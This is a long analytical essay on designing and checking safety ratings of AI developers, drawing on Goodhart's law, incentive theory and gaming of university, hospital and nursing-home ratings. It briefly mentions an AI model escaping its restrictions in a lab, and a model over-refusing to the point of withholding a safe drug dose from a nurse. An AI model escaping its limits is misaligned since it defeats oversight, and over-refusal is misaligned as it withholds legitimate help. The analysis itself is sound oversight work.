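The easiest safeguard is to number each version of the rubric, list the changes and keep the old versions available. The Transparency Index labelled its first two editions v1.0 and v1.1, and for the 2025 edition it published a chart of how the new indicators derive from the old ones. If every score carried its version number, readers would at least know that the 58 and the 41 came from different rubrics.

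### How much should a rater change?

A rubric that never changes keeps scores comparable but gradually stops measuring what matters. For example, the 2023 transparency indicators did not cover AI-generated data, which has since become important in training. If a rater keeps updating the rubric, it can track new risks, but readers can no longer tell whether companies are improving. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the Human Development Index was revised several times and is still one of the most trusted indices of its kind, so breaks in a series need not ruin its reputation.

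In 2026 the Future of Life Institute held its indicators "largely stable", keeping 35 and adding the two on safety incidents and military use. If the nine indicators in the current-harms domain count equally, the new pair makes up 3.7% of the Index. Adding the pair could lower a company's score by at most 0.16 points, and only if the company had an A+ on the domain's seven older indicators and an F on both new ones. A gap of about 0.8 grade points between OpenAI's results on the older seven and its lower results on the new pair would account for its fall of 0.03. That gap is roughly the distance from a C+ to between a C- and a D+.

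xAI's fall is too large for this explanation. It went from a D to a score of 0.65, and if the earlier edition also rounded down, it lost at least 0.35 points. Reviewers can give the new indicators more than an equal share, so these limits are not strict, but they suggest that xAI's lower grade has other causes.

U.S. News & World Report went much further with its 2023 ranking of American universities. Wake Forest University (2023), which had done well on several of the dropped factors, counted 19 factors in the new formula, of which seven were new, ten had different weights and only two were unchanged. U.S. News had removed five old factors, including class size and alumni giving. Those five had made up 18% of the score, according to *U.S. News and World Report changes criteria, community unconcerned by lower ranking* in The Observer, Case Western Reserve University's student newspaper.

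CBS News' *U.S. News' 2024 college ranking boosts public universities* reports that more than a dozen public universities rose 50 places, and the University of Texas at San Antonio rose 92. SMU's *2024 U.S. News and World Report* reports that public universities in Texas rose 35 places on average, while private ones there fell about 14. The top five stayed in the same order, probably because those universities do well under almost any formula.

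Vanderbilt University fell from 13th to 18th. Its chancellor, Daniel Diermeier, wrote in Inside Higher Ed that 107 universities, a quarter of the list, had moved at least 30 places, largely because of the new method. Diermeier had an obvious grievance, and his figure would be more informative alongside the number of universities that move that far in an ordinary year. Even so, a university could not rise 92 places in a year by improving its teaching.

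Axios' *Vanderbilt doubles down on criticism of U.S. News rankings* (2023) quotes a statement in which U.S. News defended the changes as reflecting "the changing landscape of higher education". That is a good reason to change a formula, and giving more weight to how poorer students fare is a reasonable choice. NBC Philadelphia reported that U.S. News also warned that changes in method and in schools' own data can shift ranks significantly. Publishing each university's rank under the old formula for one more year would have been far more useful than the warning, because applicants could have seen whether the new method or the school's data had changed its rank.

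### Should an unchanged practice lose marks?

Raters of AI developers face a version of this problem that university rankings mostly avoid. Suppose a developer gives outside experts two weeks to test each new model, and keeps doing so for years while its models become far more capable. Two weeks may no longer be enough, even though the developer's practice has not changed.

The case for lowering the company's score is that the same precaution now leaves more danger. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities in 2026 and wrote working attacks for them, some for under $50 a run. Two weeks of testing might have been enough for a model that could barely write a working program, but missing a dangerous ability in a system like Mythos could be disastrous. If a rating is meant to show how well a company manages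 its risks, it should fall when the risks outgrow the precautions.

The argument against this is that readers also use scores to judge conduct. A company that kept its testing programme would appear to be getting worse, just like one that had cut its programme in half. Employees who had fought to protect the testing budget would see no benefit in the score. The rater would also have to decide how much more dangerous models had become, and could lower every company's score without citing anything a company had done.

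The argument for lowering the score is stronger for regulators and the public, who need to know whether the precautions are enough. A rater can answer much of the objection by making the requirement conditional. For example, the rubric might require two weeks of outside testing for full marks, or eight weeks if the model can find unknown software vulnerabilities without human help. The wording stays the same each year, so scores remain comparable, and a company that keeps its testing the same loses marks only when its own model reaches a threshold it knew about in advance. The rater can then report that the score fell because the model changed.

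Such a rule gives developers a reason to avoid testing thoroughly for dangerous abilities. The rater should apply the stricter requirement to any leading model unless the developer has good evidence that the model falls below the threshold.

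## The theory of gaming and improvement

Gaming a rating means raising the score without improving what it stands for. A developer does this if it avoids testing for dangerous abilities so that the rater holds it to an easier standard. Gaming need not break any rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) defines it as using methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" to gain an unintended advantage. The paper gives the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school chose pupils by the number of books at home, parents could fill their attics with books that nobody reads.

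### Gaming, improvement, disclosure and lying

A developer can raise its score for outside testing in several ways:

| Response | Example | Is the practice better? | Is the evidence true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Gives outside experts eight weeks with each new model instead of two | Yes | Yes |
| Honest disclosure | Publishes the fact that it already gave them eight weeks | No | Yes |
| Gaming | Gives them eight weeks with an old model that poses little danger | No | Yes |
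| Lying | Gives them two weeks and reports eight | No | No |

Honest disclosure and gaming both use true evidence to raise a developer's score without changing what the developer does, but disclosure makes the score more accurate and gaming makes it less accurate.

Gaming and improvement are often hard to tell apart. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) quotes the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven ways teachers prepare pupils for tests. Supporters of testing hope for three of them: working more effectively, teaching more and working harder. Cheating is at the other extreme. Reallocation, alignment and coaching fall in between, and may or may not help pupils learn.

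Hiring staff to write better safety documents is a similar borderline case. Suppose a developer hires three writers, and SaferAI's marks for its safety framework rise from 25% to 50% on many criteria. If the new text explains what the testers already do, the developer has disclosed more. If the text commits managers to a risk limit they had left open, and they keep to it, the developer has improved. If the writers change "we may consider" to "we will", and nobody tells the testing team, the developer has gamed the rating. A rater who reads only the document can't tell these cases apart.

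Whether a change is improvement or gaming also depends on what the score is taken to measure. A firmer promise is a real improvement to a company's framework, because a regulator can enforce it, but it becomes gaming when readers take the score as a measure of how the company behaves.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase, quoted by Manheim (2020) in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns real regularities, not spurious ones. These regularities hold only while the institutions around them stay the same. For example, publishing a detailed model card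 may have been a sign of careful testing when nobody gave marks for it, because only careful companies bothered.

Campbell's law comes from the social scientist Donald Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This goes further than Goodhart's law because it implies that a safety rating could make safety work worse, as well as become less accurate.

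Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In the **regressional** form, a high score reflects both good practice and lucky errors, so whoever picks the top scorer picks some luck too. Suppose the quality of developers' practices and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. A developer that scores 10 points above average can then be expected to be only 5 points better than average, even if every company is honest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form to correct, since a statistician can shrink extreme scores towards the average. The correction matters more when errors are occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the distribution of the gap between measure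 and goal determines whether pushing the measure too far is useless or harmful, and that long tails favour harm.

An **extremal** failure occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary scores breaks down for extreme ones. Among models that refuse between 80% and 95% of harmful requests, a higher rate probably means a safer model. A developer that pushes the rate to 100% may produce a model that won't tell a nurse the safe dose of a drug. *Embedded Agency* notes that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply outside the observed range.

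A **causal** failure occurs when the rater's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. Suppose the companies with clear frameworks have been those that thought hard about risk. The rater then publishes a template to help the others. Every framework becomes clear, so the rater can no longer use clarity to tell which companies have thought hard about risk.

**Adversarial** effects arise when companies respond to a measure in ways that serve their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. If a rater gave marks for each safety incident a company reported and resolved, companies might submit long lists of trivial glitches.

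Only the adversarial mechanism involves gaming. A rater who sees high scores that mean little should therefore not assume that companies have manipulated them.

### Rewarding one task when another goes unmeasured

If a rating rewards only part of a company's safety work, the company can neglect the rest without manipulating the rating. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute about paying teachers based on their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

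A simple version of their model has a developer choose how much effort *d* to put into documents, which the rater can measure, and how much effort *r* to put into real risk reduction, which the rater can't. The rating gives a reward of *a* for each unit of *d*. The developer also has its own reasons to reduce risk, such as lawsuits or conscientious staff, worth *s* for each unit of *r*. It chooses *d* and *r* to maximise

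*ad* + *sr* − (½*d*² + ½*r*² + *kdr*)

The part in brackets is the cost of the effort. The number *k* measures how much work on one task makes the other more expensive, and lies between 0 and 1 when both need the same staff. As long as the developer does some of each, its best choice is

*d* = (*a* − *ks*) / (1 − *k*²)

*r* = (*s* − *ka*) / (1 − *k*²)

A larger *a* raises *d* and lowers *r*. With *s* = 10 and *k* = 0.5, the developer responds like this:

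| Reward for documents (*a*) | Effort on documents | Effort on risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 14 | 12 | 4 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |

The developer becomes no less concerned about risk as the reward rises. It just has something more profitable to do with its staff.

A stronger reward lowers *r* by *k* times as much as it raises *d*. The public therefore gains only if a unit of documents is worth more than *k* units of risk reduction. If the tasks help each other, *k* is negative and the reward increases both. This could happen if having to record each test makes it easier for engineers to repeat it on the next model.

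Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that if workers can shift effort freely between tasks, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, it is best to offer no incentive for the measured one. They use this to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. Such a bonus would lead the builder to hurry and skip the careful work that the owner can't measure. With a fixed fee, a builder who takes some pleasure in the job will still put some effort into both speed and care.

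For a rater, this means a poor indicator can be worse than none. But unlike an employer who drops a bonus, a rater who drops an indicator withholds information from regulators and buyers as well as removing an incentive. It can therefore make sense to publish the information without adding it to the score.

Another remedy is to give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. This counts in favour of the developer that hired three writers, because its testers no longer have to stop testing to fill in the rater's forms, although the writers' salaries may still come out of the testing budget.

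### How often a rater has to check

Raters can also reduce the reward for paperwork that reflects no real risk reduction. Suppose a staff-month spent on such paperwork earns 3 rating points, while one spent on real risk reduction earns 1. A company with 12 staff-months could earn 36 points from paperwork alone or 12 from real work alone, so if it cares only about its score, it will do only paperwork.

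Now suppose the rater finds each piece of unsupported paperwork with probability *p* and deducts *F* points for it. A month of paperwork then earns 3 − *pF* on average, and real work wins if

3 − *pF* < 1, or *pF* > 2

If *F* is 10, *p* has to exceed 0.2, so the rater must check more than one claim in five.

This assumes that each staff-month produces one claim, that checks are always right, and that the company knows *p* and *F* and cares only about its average score. Small changes to the case alter the answer considerably:

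| Change | Share of claims the rater must check |
|---|---|
| None | More than 20% |
| The company also loses the 3 points it gained | More than 15% |
| Real work earns no points | More than 30% |
| Checks expose only half of unsupported claims | More than 40% |
| Checks expose 80% of unsupported claims but wrongly condemn 10% of sound ones | More than 29% |
| The company has only 4 points left to lose | More than 50% |

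The last row is awkward for raters because scores usually can't go below zero. The lowest-rated companies therefore have the least to lose, and raters have to check them most.

The arithmetic doesn't cover some failures. A company that thinks the rater is bluffing will keep producing paperwork whatever the real value of *p*. And if a month of real work costs more than one point is worth to the company, checks will stop the paperwork but won't lead the company to do the real work.

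*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the general rule. Checks deter faking exactly when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss if caught, is at least as large as the saving from faking. In the paper's example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or invent assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses 2 if caught. At a 5% chance of detection, faking costs 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. At 40% it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The tipping point is 20%, where both options cost 0.6. Only the chance of detection changes between these cases, so how easy an indicator is to game depends partly on how well the rater checks it.

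Deterrence depends on the penalty multiplied by the chance of being checked, so a deduction of 40 points with one check in 20 deters gaming as well as a deduction of 10 with one check in five. The larger deduction is riskier for honest companies, because a single mistaken finding would take away 40 points, enough to ruin a company's rating. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an institution that bears none of the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checks. Mistaken accusations accumulate with more checking, however, so the best amount in their model is just enough to deter gaming. A rater who can only guess at companies' costs would be wise to check somewhat more than that.

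### Which rules reward real work

If a rater can't check, it has to design the score so that developers don't benefit from gaming it. Computer scientists use the term "strategic classification" for the problem of judging people who know the rule and respond to it. Hardt and colleagues model it as a game in which Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting Contestant, and Contestant can then change its features. Jury wants to judge Contestant by its original features. Contestant makes changes only if they cost less than acceptance is worth.

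Jury can therefore raise the pass mark to allow for gaming. Suppose a government wants to buy only from developers that deserve at least 60 points, and any developer would add up to 15 points by polishing its documents to win the contract. With a pass mark of 75, only developers that deserve at least 60 can pass.

Hardt and colleagues tested a method of this kind on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even with little gaming and with errors in its assumptions about how hard gaming is. With a higher bar for safety ratings, however, a developer that deserves 70 points but refuses to polish its documents would fail, while one that deserves 60 and polishes them would pass. The method also goes wrong if some companies can polish more easily than others, as those with big policy teams probably can.

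Hardt and colleagues treat every change that the party being scored makes as gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan ask when a scoring rule can instead lead people to make the kind of effort the evaluator wants. Under their condition, a rule can induce a given kind of work unless the company could replace it with a smaller total amount of other work and do at least as well on every indicator.

Here is an example with two indicators and three ways to spend a staff-month:

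| Staff-month spent on | Marks for the test report | Marks in an independent attack test |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing real weaknesses | 2 | 2 |
| Polishing the report | 3 | 0 |
| Training the model to resist only well-known attacks | 0 | 3 |

Polishing raises the report indicator faster than real work does, and narrow training does the same for the other indicator. But to match one month of real work on both, the company would need two thirds of a month of polishing and two thirds of a month of narrow training, or 1⅓ months in total. Real work therefore raises the overall score fastest if the weights are balanced, with each indicator getting between a third and two thirds of the total weight. If the report counted for 80%, polishing would raise the score by 2.4 a month and real work by 2.0.

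If polishing and narrow training earned 5 marks a month instead of 3, the company could replace a month of real work with 0.8 months of the other two, and no choice of weights would help. A more complex formula wouldn't help either, because Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule in which higher marks never hurt can induce the desired effort, some weighted sum can too. A rater whose indicators fail this test has to change them. In the paperwork case, a third of a month of paperwork earns as much as a month of real work, so a score based only on that indicator could never reward real work.

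The best indicators to add are therefore those that improve with real safety work but not with paperwork. The result assumes that companies respond optimally and that the rater knows how effort turns into marks. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the problem to people who don't fully know the rule or what causes what, which is closer to the position of a developer rated by an expert panel.

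### Telling gaming from improvement requires knowing causes

Raters often don't know what causes what either. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who respond to the rule by contributing more are improving if contributing makes people better programmers, but gaming if good programmers just tend to contribute more. The data on past applicants could look identical in both cases.

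Safety committees on company boards pose the same problem. If developers with such committees have fewer incidents, the committees may be preventing them, or careful companies may be more likely to set up committees. Giving marks for committees will improve safety only if the committees themselves prevent some incidents.

Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reward improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal relationships among the features, because anyone with a reliable procedure for designing such rules could use it to work out those relationships. According to *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), later researchers have dealt with this difficulty by assuming part of the causal structure, by experimenting, or by using changes in published rules to infer causes. A safety rater could try the last approach by checking whether incidents fall after it adds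 an indicator, but with only a dozen companies and a few incidents, it would learn very little.

An indicator that doesn't cause safety can still encourage it if the easiest way to raise the indicator is to do the real work. For example, a test report doesn't make a model safer, but if the rater demands raw logs, failed attempts and exact settings, running the tests may take less effort than inventing a convincing record of them. Raters should therefore look for documents that are hard to produce without doing the work.

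### How much of the rubric to publish

Hiding the rubric seems sensible because companies can't aim at targets they can't see. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict the questions. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this reasoning holds. In their model, someone divides effort between two tasks and knows privately which is easier, while the person who sets the rewards wants effort balanced between them.

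For example, a developer might have ten staff-months to divide between two domains. Each month earns 1.1 points in domain A, which the developer finds slightly easier, or 1 point in domain B. The rater can publish equal weights, or it can announce that one domain will count for 80% and toss a coin afterwards to decide which.

| | Equal weights | Coin favours A | Coin favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
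| Ten months on A | 5.50 | 8.80 | 2.20 |
| Five months on each | 5.25 | 5.40 | 5.10 |

Under equal weights, the developer puts everything into A, because balancing A and B would lower its score by a quarter of a point for no benefit. With the coin, balance still lowers its average score by the same amount, but it now protects the developer from a score of 2.20. A developer that fears a terrible score will give up a quarter of a point for that protection. The rater can't get the same result by lowering the weight on A, because other developers may find B easier and the rater doesn't know which ones do.

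Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent scheme does better than uncertain weights in any of these situations:

- the person has no private knowledge about which task is easier
- the person doesn't mind risk enough to work on both tasks
- the tasks don't complement each other enough to make balance worthwhile

Developers surely know more than raters about which improvements are easy for them, and identifying a risk does little good without treating it. It is less clear whether developers fear a bad score enough. Uncertain weights also don't prevent empty paperwork, since a company can spread it evenly across every domain.

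A more basic reason for a rater to hesitate is that a published geometric mean encourages balance without any secrecy. Ederer and colleagues compare only schemes that end in a weighted sum, because more general formulas can be hard to understand, but a geometric mean is fairly simple. In the example, it would give the developer zero for putting everything into A and 5.24 for an even split.

The model leaves out some drawbacks of secrecy. Secrecy can hide a rater's bias, because outsiders can't recompute a ranking or notice that a weight suits a funder. It also leaves developers that want to improve guessing what good practice looks like. Rules also seldom stay secret. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work out a rule from its results, and Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders. A large developer could hire a former reviewer to explain the rubric, which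 would give it an advantage over a small developer without that help.

### Middle courses

A rater can publish its rules and still keep some details unpredictable, the most useful being which claims it will check. The rater publishes every criterion, the share of claims it will check and the penalty, then draws the claims at random once companies have submitted their evidence. Suppose a company makes 40 claims, five of them unsupported, and the rater checks nine. The sample has a 74% chance of including at least one unsupported claim. If the rater makes the draw in public, nobody can accuse it of targeting a particular company. Random checks work only if the checker can see enough inside the company to recognise an unsupported claim.

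A rater could also rotate its indicators by publishing a list of 60 and scoring a random 30 in each edition. This covers more indicators for the same scoring effort. But if every indicator is equally likely to be scored, a company that cares only about its average score has as much reason as before to focus on the ones that are easiest to satisfy. Rotation also makes editions harder to compare, so the rater would need to score a fixed core of indicators in every edition.

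Raters can assess model behaviour with held-out tests, whose questions they never publish. A developer may know that a test covers help with cyberattacks, but can't train a model on the exact requests. Manheim warns that secret measures degrade with use and work best if the evaluator replaces them each time, as schools do with exams. Even then, people who know the usual type of question have an unfair advantage. Held-out tests have no direct equivalent for written policies, but a rater could wait until a developer has released several models and then ask for the full test records of one chosen at random.

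Choosing the weights after seeing the evidence also makes them hard to exploit, but Manheim notes that this looks unfair and can corrupt whoever chooses them. A rater that wants unpredictable weights would do better to commit in advance to a public random draw.

The cheapest of Manheim's suggestions to carry out is "pre-gaming", which means imagining how people will exploit a measure before adopting it. A safety rater could pay two former employees of AI developers to earn as many marks as they can for an imaginary company that does no safety work. The rater would then need to add a check to any indicator on which they succeed, or give it less weight.

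## How universities, hospitals and companies have gamed ratings

Universities, hospitals and companies found ways to raise their scores long before anyone rated AI developers. Some reported false numbers, which works only if the rater never checks the records. Others turned away difficult patients or rewrote their policies, which checking the records would not expose because the records were accurate.

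### False figures at Columbia and Temple

Columbia University entered the U.S. News ranking of American universities in 18th place in 1988 and had climbed to second by the 2022 edition. About 80% of a university's score came from numbers that the university had collected itself. In February 2022 a mathematics professor at Columbia compared several of those numbers with what the university had published elsewhere or told the government. Thaddeus (2022), in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking*, found discrepancies that all favoured Columbia:

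| Measure | Weight in the ranking | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with fewer than 20 students | Part of 8% for class size | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% | 100% | 96% at most |
| Faculty who work full time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% |
| Students per faculty member | 1% | 6 | 8–11 |

Thaddeus built a spreadsheet of class sizes from Columbia's online directory, which gave the enrolment of every course. The directory didn't show which graduate courses included undergraduates, so he calculated the figure twice, assuming first that none did and then that nearly all did. The true figure had to lie between the two results. The gap in full-time faculty arose because Columbia had told U.S. News that it had 173 part-time faculty outside medicine but had told the government that it had 1,662.

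In June 2022, Provost Mary Boyce announced that Columbia would submit no data that year while it reviewed its process (Boyce, *Provost Mary Boyce’s Statement Regarding U.S. News and World Report’s Undergraduate Survey*, 2022). In September, Columbia admitted to "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class size and faculty degrees, and reported that 57% of classes were small and 95.3% of faculty had the highest degree (Columbia University, *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets*, 2022). The 57% is below even Thaddeus's range, but it covers a later term. Columbia also began publishing the standard data form that nearly all its peers already published, and had a consulting firm review the figures.

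A few days later U.S. News ranked Columbia 18th without any new data from the university, so the rank does not show where honest data would have placed it. BestColleges' *Columbia Drops to No. 18 in Latest College Ranking* notes that colleges that submit nothing usually fall well below their reputations. Thaddeus, quoted in Fortune (2022), called it ridiculous to conclude that Columbia was the 18th best university. Columbia left the ranking in 2023. According to a New York Times report quoted by TaxProf Blog (2025), it later agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by former students, without formally admitting wrongdoing.

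A jury decided that the dean of Temple University's Fox School of Business meant to deceive, which nobody has proved of Columbia. According to the facts shown at trial, as set out in the appeal judgment *United States of America v. Moshe Porat* (Chung, 2023), Fox told U.S. News that every student entering its online MBA had taken the GMAT, the usual admissions test for business schools, when the true share was much lower. The programme rose from ninth place in 2014 to first in 2015 and stayed there for four years. False figures also helped the part-time MBA rise from 53rd to seventh. Enrolment in the online programme grew from 133 to 336, and prosecutors estimated that the extra students in the two programmes brought in nearly $40 million in tuition.

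U.S. News came close to catching this. Temple University's *Findings and Recommendations from Jones Day Investigation into Rankings Information* reports that U.S. News emailed the school in November 2016 to ask how all 198 new students could have taken a test that the school's website said it sometimes waived. An employee replied without really answering, and the programme kept its first place. The school's committee that used to approve survey answers had stopped meeting in 2013 on the dean's initiative. In January 2018, administrators who knew the 100% figure was false saw it in an article about the programme's fourth consecutive first place, and the school reported itself.

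U.S. News removed the online programme's rank and later put both programmes 41st. Online enrolment fell to 144 within a year. The dean, Moshe Porat, was sentenced to 14 months in prison and fined $250,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Temple Business School Dean Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Porat still says he is innocent and blames a subordinate.

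Temple changed its practices more than U.S. News did after the university's rankings scandal. *Embracing Transparency After A Rankings Scandal* (Moody, 2025) describes a Data Verification Unit that now checks any figure the university releases, including claims in admissions brochures. U.S. News told Inside Higher Ed in 2018 that it "relies on schools to accurately report their data". When Moody asked seven years later whether and how it verifies what schools submit, U.S. News didn't answer.

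Raters of AI developers also rely on self-reporting, through surveys and company-written reports, but they have far fewer organisations to check. The ranking that Columbia climbed covered 392 universities, while a rater of nine developers can compare every answer with whatever else the company has published. Developers seem to have less to gain from lying, since nobody has shown that a better safety grade brings in customers on the scale of Temple's. Lying also carries a legal risk. Porat lied to U.S. News and the money came from students, but the appeal court held that prosecutors didn't have to show that the party deceived was the one that lost money. A developer that lied to a rater and then advertised its grade to customers might face a similar charge.

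Raters of AI developers often lack a second record to check a company's claims against. They can ask outside experts whether they really had eight weeks with a model, but only people inside the company know whether its safety team can stop a launch. Thaddeus could publish accusations against his employer under his own name, which is harder for someone who has signed a non-disparagement agreement like Meta's.

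### What a second record revealed about nursing homes

CMS, the agency behind the hospital stars, also gives American nursing homes one to five stars. Until April 2018, it based their staffing ratings on the homes' own reports, which covered only the two weeks before an inspection. It then switched to daily payroll records. KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’* compared the two methods for more than 14,000 homes and found that seven in ten had lower staffing under the new one, with an average decrease of 12%. McKnight's, a trade publication, reports that a study by researchers at Harvard and Vanderbilt also found 70% of homes had reported more staff than their payrolls showed. The gap was widest at for-profit homes.

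CMS pointed out that the two methods cover different periods and count nurses' hours differently, so the 12% gap is not a measure of lying. A trade association likened the comparison to one between Fahrenheit and Celsius. In Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2019), David Grabowski, one of the Harvard researchers, gave two likely reasons for the gap: the homes reported the old figures themselves, and they had unusually many staff on duty around inspections. The second reason means a home could report its staffing truthfully and still mislead, because the rater had asked about two weeks when staffing was unusually high.

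Many nursing homes kept their staffing stars after the data improved, even though their recorded staffing had fallen, because CMS was grading homes against one another.

Nursing homes still report their residents' injuries themselves. Researchers can check these reports against the bills that hospitals send to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, for treating the injured. Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, matched the two sets of records for 2011 to 2017. They found that homes had reported only 60.0% of the 98,669 serious falls for which hospitals had treated long-term residents.

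| | Homes that reported under half of serious falls | Homes that reported over 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays for serious falls, per 100 residents | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Published rate of serious falls | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Average quality rating (stars) | 3.69 | 3.52 |

Residents of the two groups of homes went to hospital after falls about equally often, but the homes that reported fewer falls looked safer and had slightly higher star ratings for quality. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reached the same conclusion with different data in its 2025 report, *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, which found that the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported their falls. CMS agreed with the inspector general's recommendation to make the data complete and accurate but has not yet carried it out.

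Some of this underreporting is probably carelessness, though the reason hardly matters to a family choosing a home. The homes reported 67.7% of serious pressure ulcers, and in states where they reported more falls they tended to report fewer ulcers, which doesn't look like a general habit of concealment. *Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018) studied inflated self-reports at 1,219 Californian homes. The researchers estimated that at least 6% of homes inflated their reports, according to UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings*. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 40%, which is the share of falls that went unreported for any reason.

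AI safety ratings have almost the same weakness. Journalists and users may notice when a released model does harm, but the developer may hold the only record of an internal test that goes wrong or a model that escapes its restrictions in the lab. The Future of Life Institute's new indicator on safety incidents could make a developer that investigates and publishes its incidents look worse than one that doesn't, unless reviewers allow for how hard each company searches for incidents.

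### Effort moved to whatever the rater measures

From 2001 the English government rated hospitals from zero to three stars, mostly on whether they met targets such as those for waiting times. Managers of hospitals with zero stars could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collected evidence of how hospitals and ambulance services responded.

Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. At some services, recorded times bunched just under eight minutes, and the number of calls dropped sharply after that. The number would have tailed off smoothly if crews had only been driving as fast as they could. Inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" their times. Services also had some freedom over which calls to count as life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over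 50%.

Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours of their coming through the door, so some left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by postponing follow-up appointments, which had no target. An estimated 25 patients lost some of their sight as a result.

This is an example of the multitasking problem that harmed patients, but the targets also reduced waiting times. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% in 2004, though some of that fall may have come from keeping patients in ambulances outside. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) provides a stronger test for planned operations by comparing England with Scotland, which didn't punish hospitals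 in the same way. Waiting times fell in England relative to Scotland, with no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely watched care or sent patients home in worse health. A national average can miss serious harm at a single eye hospital, but it would be wrong to conclude from the cases of gaming alone that the targets failed.

Nursing homes can respond to inspections in a similar way, by improving for a few days. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, used the daily payroll data to measure staffing around each home's annual inspection. On the peak day, the average home had 10.2 more nurse hours and 6.6 more nurse assistant hours than usual. These increases are about a quarter and more than a third, respectively, of the normal difference between weekdays and weekends. The day after the inspection, staffing was back to normal or slightly below.

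The resulting ratings still gave some indication of quality. Chen and Dillender compared death rates between patients who lived closer to a highly rated home and those who lived closer to a poorly rated one, because people tend to choose a home nearby. The two groups were equally ill on arrival, so a difference in deaths would point to the homes as the cause. Going to a home with an above-median rating lowered the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, a relative drop of about 5%. The link was stronger among homes that had added fewer staff for the inspection.

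Because homes brought in temporary staff for inspections, the inspections overstated how good the homes usually were, but they still distinguished better homes from worse ones to some extent. Ratings explained only about a tenth of the variation in the homes' effects on mortality. The temporary staff are a serious problem for a regulator checking whether a home meets a minimum standard, but they matter less to a family comparing two homes that both bring them in for inspections.

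Ratings can change how an institution operates all year. For *Rankings and Reactivity*, Espeland and Sauder (2007) interviewed deans and staff at American law schools about the U.S. News ranking. Schools had moved scholarship money from applicants who needed it to applicants with high test scores. They spent heavily on brochures for the academics and lawyers who filled in the reputation survey. Because graduates whose employment status was unknown could lower a school's employment rate, careers staff tracked them down to ask whether they had jobs, which left less time for advising students. Some schools gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs. Many of the people doing this thought the ranking was a poor measure of a law school, but a school that ignored it would fall behind those that didn't.

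A sharp threshold can also lead an organisation to do just enough to meet it. After the payroll data showed that some homes had no registered nurse on some days, CMS announced in April 2018 that seven such days in a quarter would cut a home's staffing rating to one star. A day on which a nurse worked for only an hour did not count towards the seven, although the law requires eight hours every day. HHS OIG's *Some Nursing Homes’ Reported Staffing Levels in 2018 Raise Concerns* (2020) found that by the end of the year, the number of homes with seven or more days without a registered nurse had fallen by 27%, while the number with days on which a nurse worked for less than eight hours had risen by 7%.

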